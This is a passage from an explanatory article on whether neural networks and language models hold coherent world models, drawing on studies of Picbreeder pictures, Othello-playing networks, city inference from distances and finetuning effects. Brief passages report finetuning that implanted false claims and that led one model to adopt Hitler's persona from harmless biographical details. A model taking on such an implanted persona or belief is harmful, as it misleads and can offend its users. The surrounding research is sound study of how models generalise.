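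Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time, usually with no target in mind. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. The researchers then used conventional training to teach a fresh network with the same layout to reproduce the skull, and got a practically identical picture.

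The researchers also drew the activity of each unit inside the two networks, and these drawings had little in common. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. In the trained network, it did not appear until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture. Two more pictures from the website gave similar results.

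So correct output doesn't guarantee well-organized knowledge, at least in a network that has learned one picture. But that network never has to draw a second skull, so it gains little from representing the fact that skulls are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues raise this point and leave open whether training on trillions of skulls would unify the knowledge or just cover more cases with more separate pieces.

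Kumar and colleagues' own evidence from large models consists of a few prompts. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but not the first, third, fifth and seventh words in a sentence. It replaced "I" with "You" but also changed "am" to "are", which the instructions forbade. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign of entanglement. The second task could also just be harder, because following the instruction exactly produces bad grammar.

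### A board that nobody showed the network

The most cited evidence for a world model comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over their opponent's. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves, yet the researchers could work out from its internal activity what was on each square. When they altered that activity to change a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to make them.

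Vafa and colleagues applied their street-map measures to two of these networks. One had learned from championship games and the other from artificial ones.

| Games in training | Same board treated alike | Real differences respected | Legal games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Artificial | 98% | 100% | 97% |

By these measures, the second network had recovered the game almost completely. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games, like shortest routes, probably leave out much of the structure.

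Even an accurate board can depend on piecemeal rules. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of an Othello network that found a large collection of narrow rules in place of one general rule for turning over discs. One of them applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The network therefore has one board that its predictions draw on, and a heap of special cases that keep the board up to date. Whether its knowledge counts as fragmented depends on which of these one looks at. (Claude 3.5 Haiku has something similar for arithmetic, since it adds 36 and 59 partly by way of a rough estimate.)

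Networks may also keep only as much information about the board as they need. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network further to reconstruct the board. It got squares wrong, but its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. On the inductive bias probe, a transformer (the type of network behind most chatbots) that had learned Othello was no better at treating equal boards alike than one that had never seen the game, with scores of 0.70 and 0.71. But learning Othello raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which colour has more discs, from 75 to 96 percent. So it had learned something about the board that it could use for another task, even though it failed the stricter test.

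### A city located by its distances

Large language models start with far more knowledge than these small networks, and they sometimes fit new information into it without help. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues finetuned models on text that gave the distances between known cities and a place identified only as City 50337.

One distance alone can't identify City 50337 either. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 340 kilometres from London, which means it could be anywhere on a circle around London. If it is also 880 kilometres from Berlin, it must be at one of the two points where the circles cross, and a distance of 1,050 kilometres from Madrid leaves only Paris. After finetuning, the models could name the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They sometimes failed at this kind of inference,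 and smaller models were especially unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated.

This result is striking because, in the story of Russ and Hay, models couldn't join two facts they had learned perfectly. The weights already encoded Paris and its distances from other places, so linking the new label to it may have been the easiest way to fit all the training sentences at once. Russ and Hay were both new to the models. New information may spread well when it can be linked to something the model has already learned. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted also tended to spread well when they were plausible.

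A change can also spread too far. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, finetuned on 90 harmless details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, took on Hitler's persona.

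Old names for birds suggest a nineteenth-century writer, so a model trained on them can predict text better by also changing everything else that depends on when the writer lived, such as whether the telegraph is new. The result is strong evidence that the model's knowledge is connected, because if it stored its knowledge of birds and of inventions separately, training on bird names could hardly have changed what it says about inventions to match the same period.

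It fits Manheim's account just as well, though. On that account, the model already had at least two pictures of the world, one nineteenth-century and one modern, and a few bird names were enough to switch it from one to the other. Each picture was coherent enough for birds, inventions and dates to change together, but what the model had learned about birds determined which picture it used to answer questions about technology.

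### Do these findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from grouping the small networks with the chatbots. The impossible map, the missing law of gravity, the lopsided skull and the Othello board all come from networks that learned one narrow task from scratch. None of these networks was trained on text about streets, planets or games. They show that training on sequences can produce either a good model of the world or a poor one, and the Othello and taxi results suggest that the outcome depends largely on how varied the data is.

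A chatbot's training text is varied about some things and narrow about others. Writers mention Paris in guidebooks, novels, timetables and recipes, but almost all of them describe the Moon's orbit as taking its usual month. One would therefore expect the same model's knowledge of Paris to be well connected and its knowledge of the Moon to be rather poorly connected.

The papers on large language models also contradict each other less than their titles suggest. *Connecting the Dots* supplies several clear cases of a model connecting scattered information, and one is enough to show that a model can do so. Wolfram and Schein found a few clear cases where GPT-4o failed to use the same information in the same way, which is enough to show that it doesn't always do so. Both findings can be true of one model. They count against only the extreme positions, that a model uses one picture of the world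 for everything or that it has nothing except isolated pieces. Smolin and Wilder's results on betting and deciding also count against the second position.

It is also hard to judge whether a model has the right world model, because there may be several right ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write world models as programs. Of 134 working programs for games, 28 matched the reference version exactly, and most errors were additions. When all five models departed from the reference on the same game, it was probably because the situation allowed several reasonable descriptions. For more open-ended situations, 10 of 11 programs by Claude included an element of chance, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol. A program that a model writes needn't match what its weights encode, and disagreement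 between two models doesn't show that either is inconsistent. Still, a tester who compares a model with a single reference may mistake an unusual but reasonable world model for a wrong one.

Consistency tests avoid that problem, and testers could combine them with a change of premise. Suppose a model has learned from distances alone that City 50337 is Paris. Testers then edit its weights to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and ask which famous tower stands in City 50337. If the new label leads to the same knowledge as the name "Paris", the model should no longer place the tower in the city under either name. If the model built a second copy of the city while learning the distances, it will still place the tower in City 50337, though no longer in Paris.
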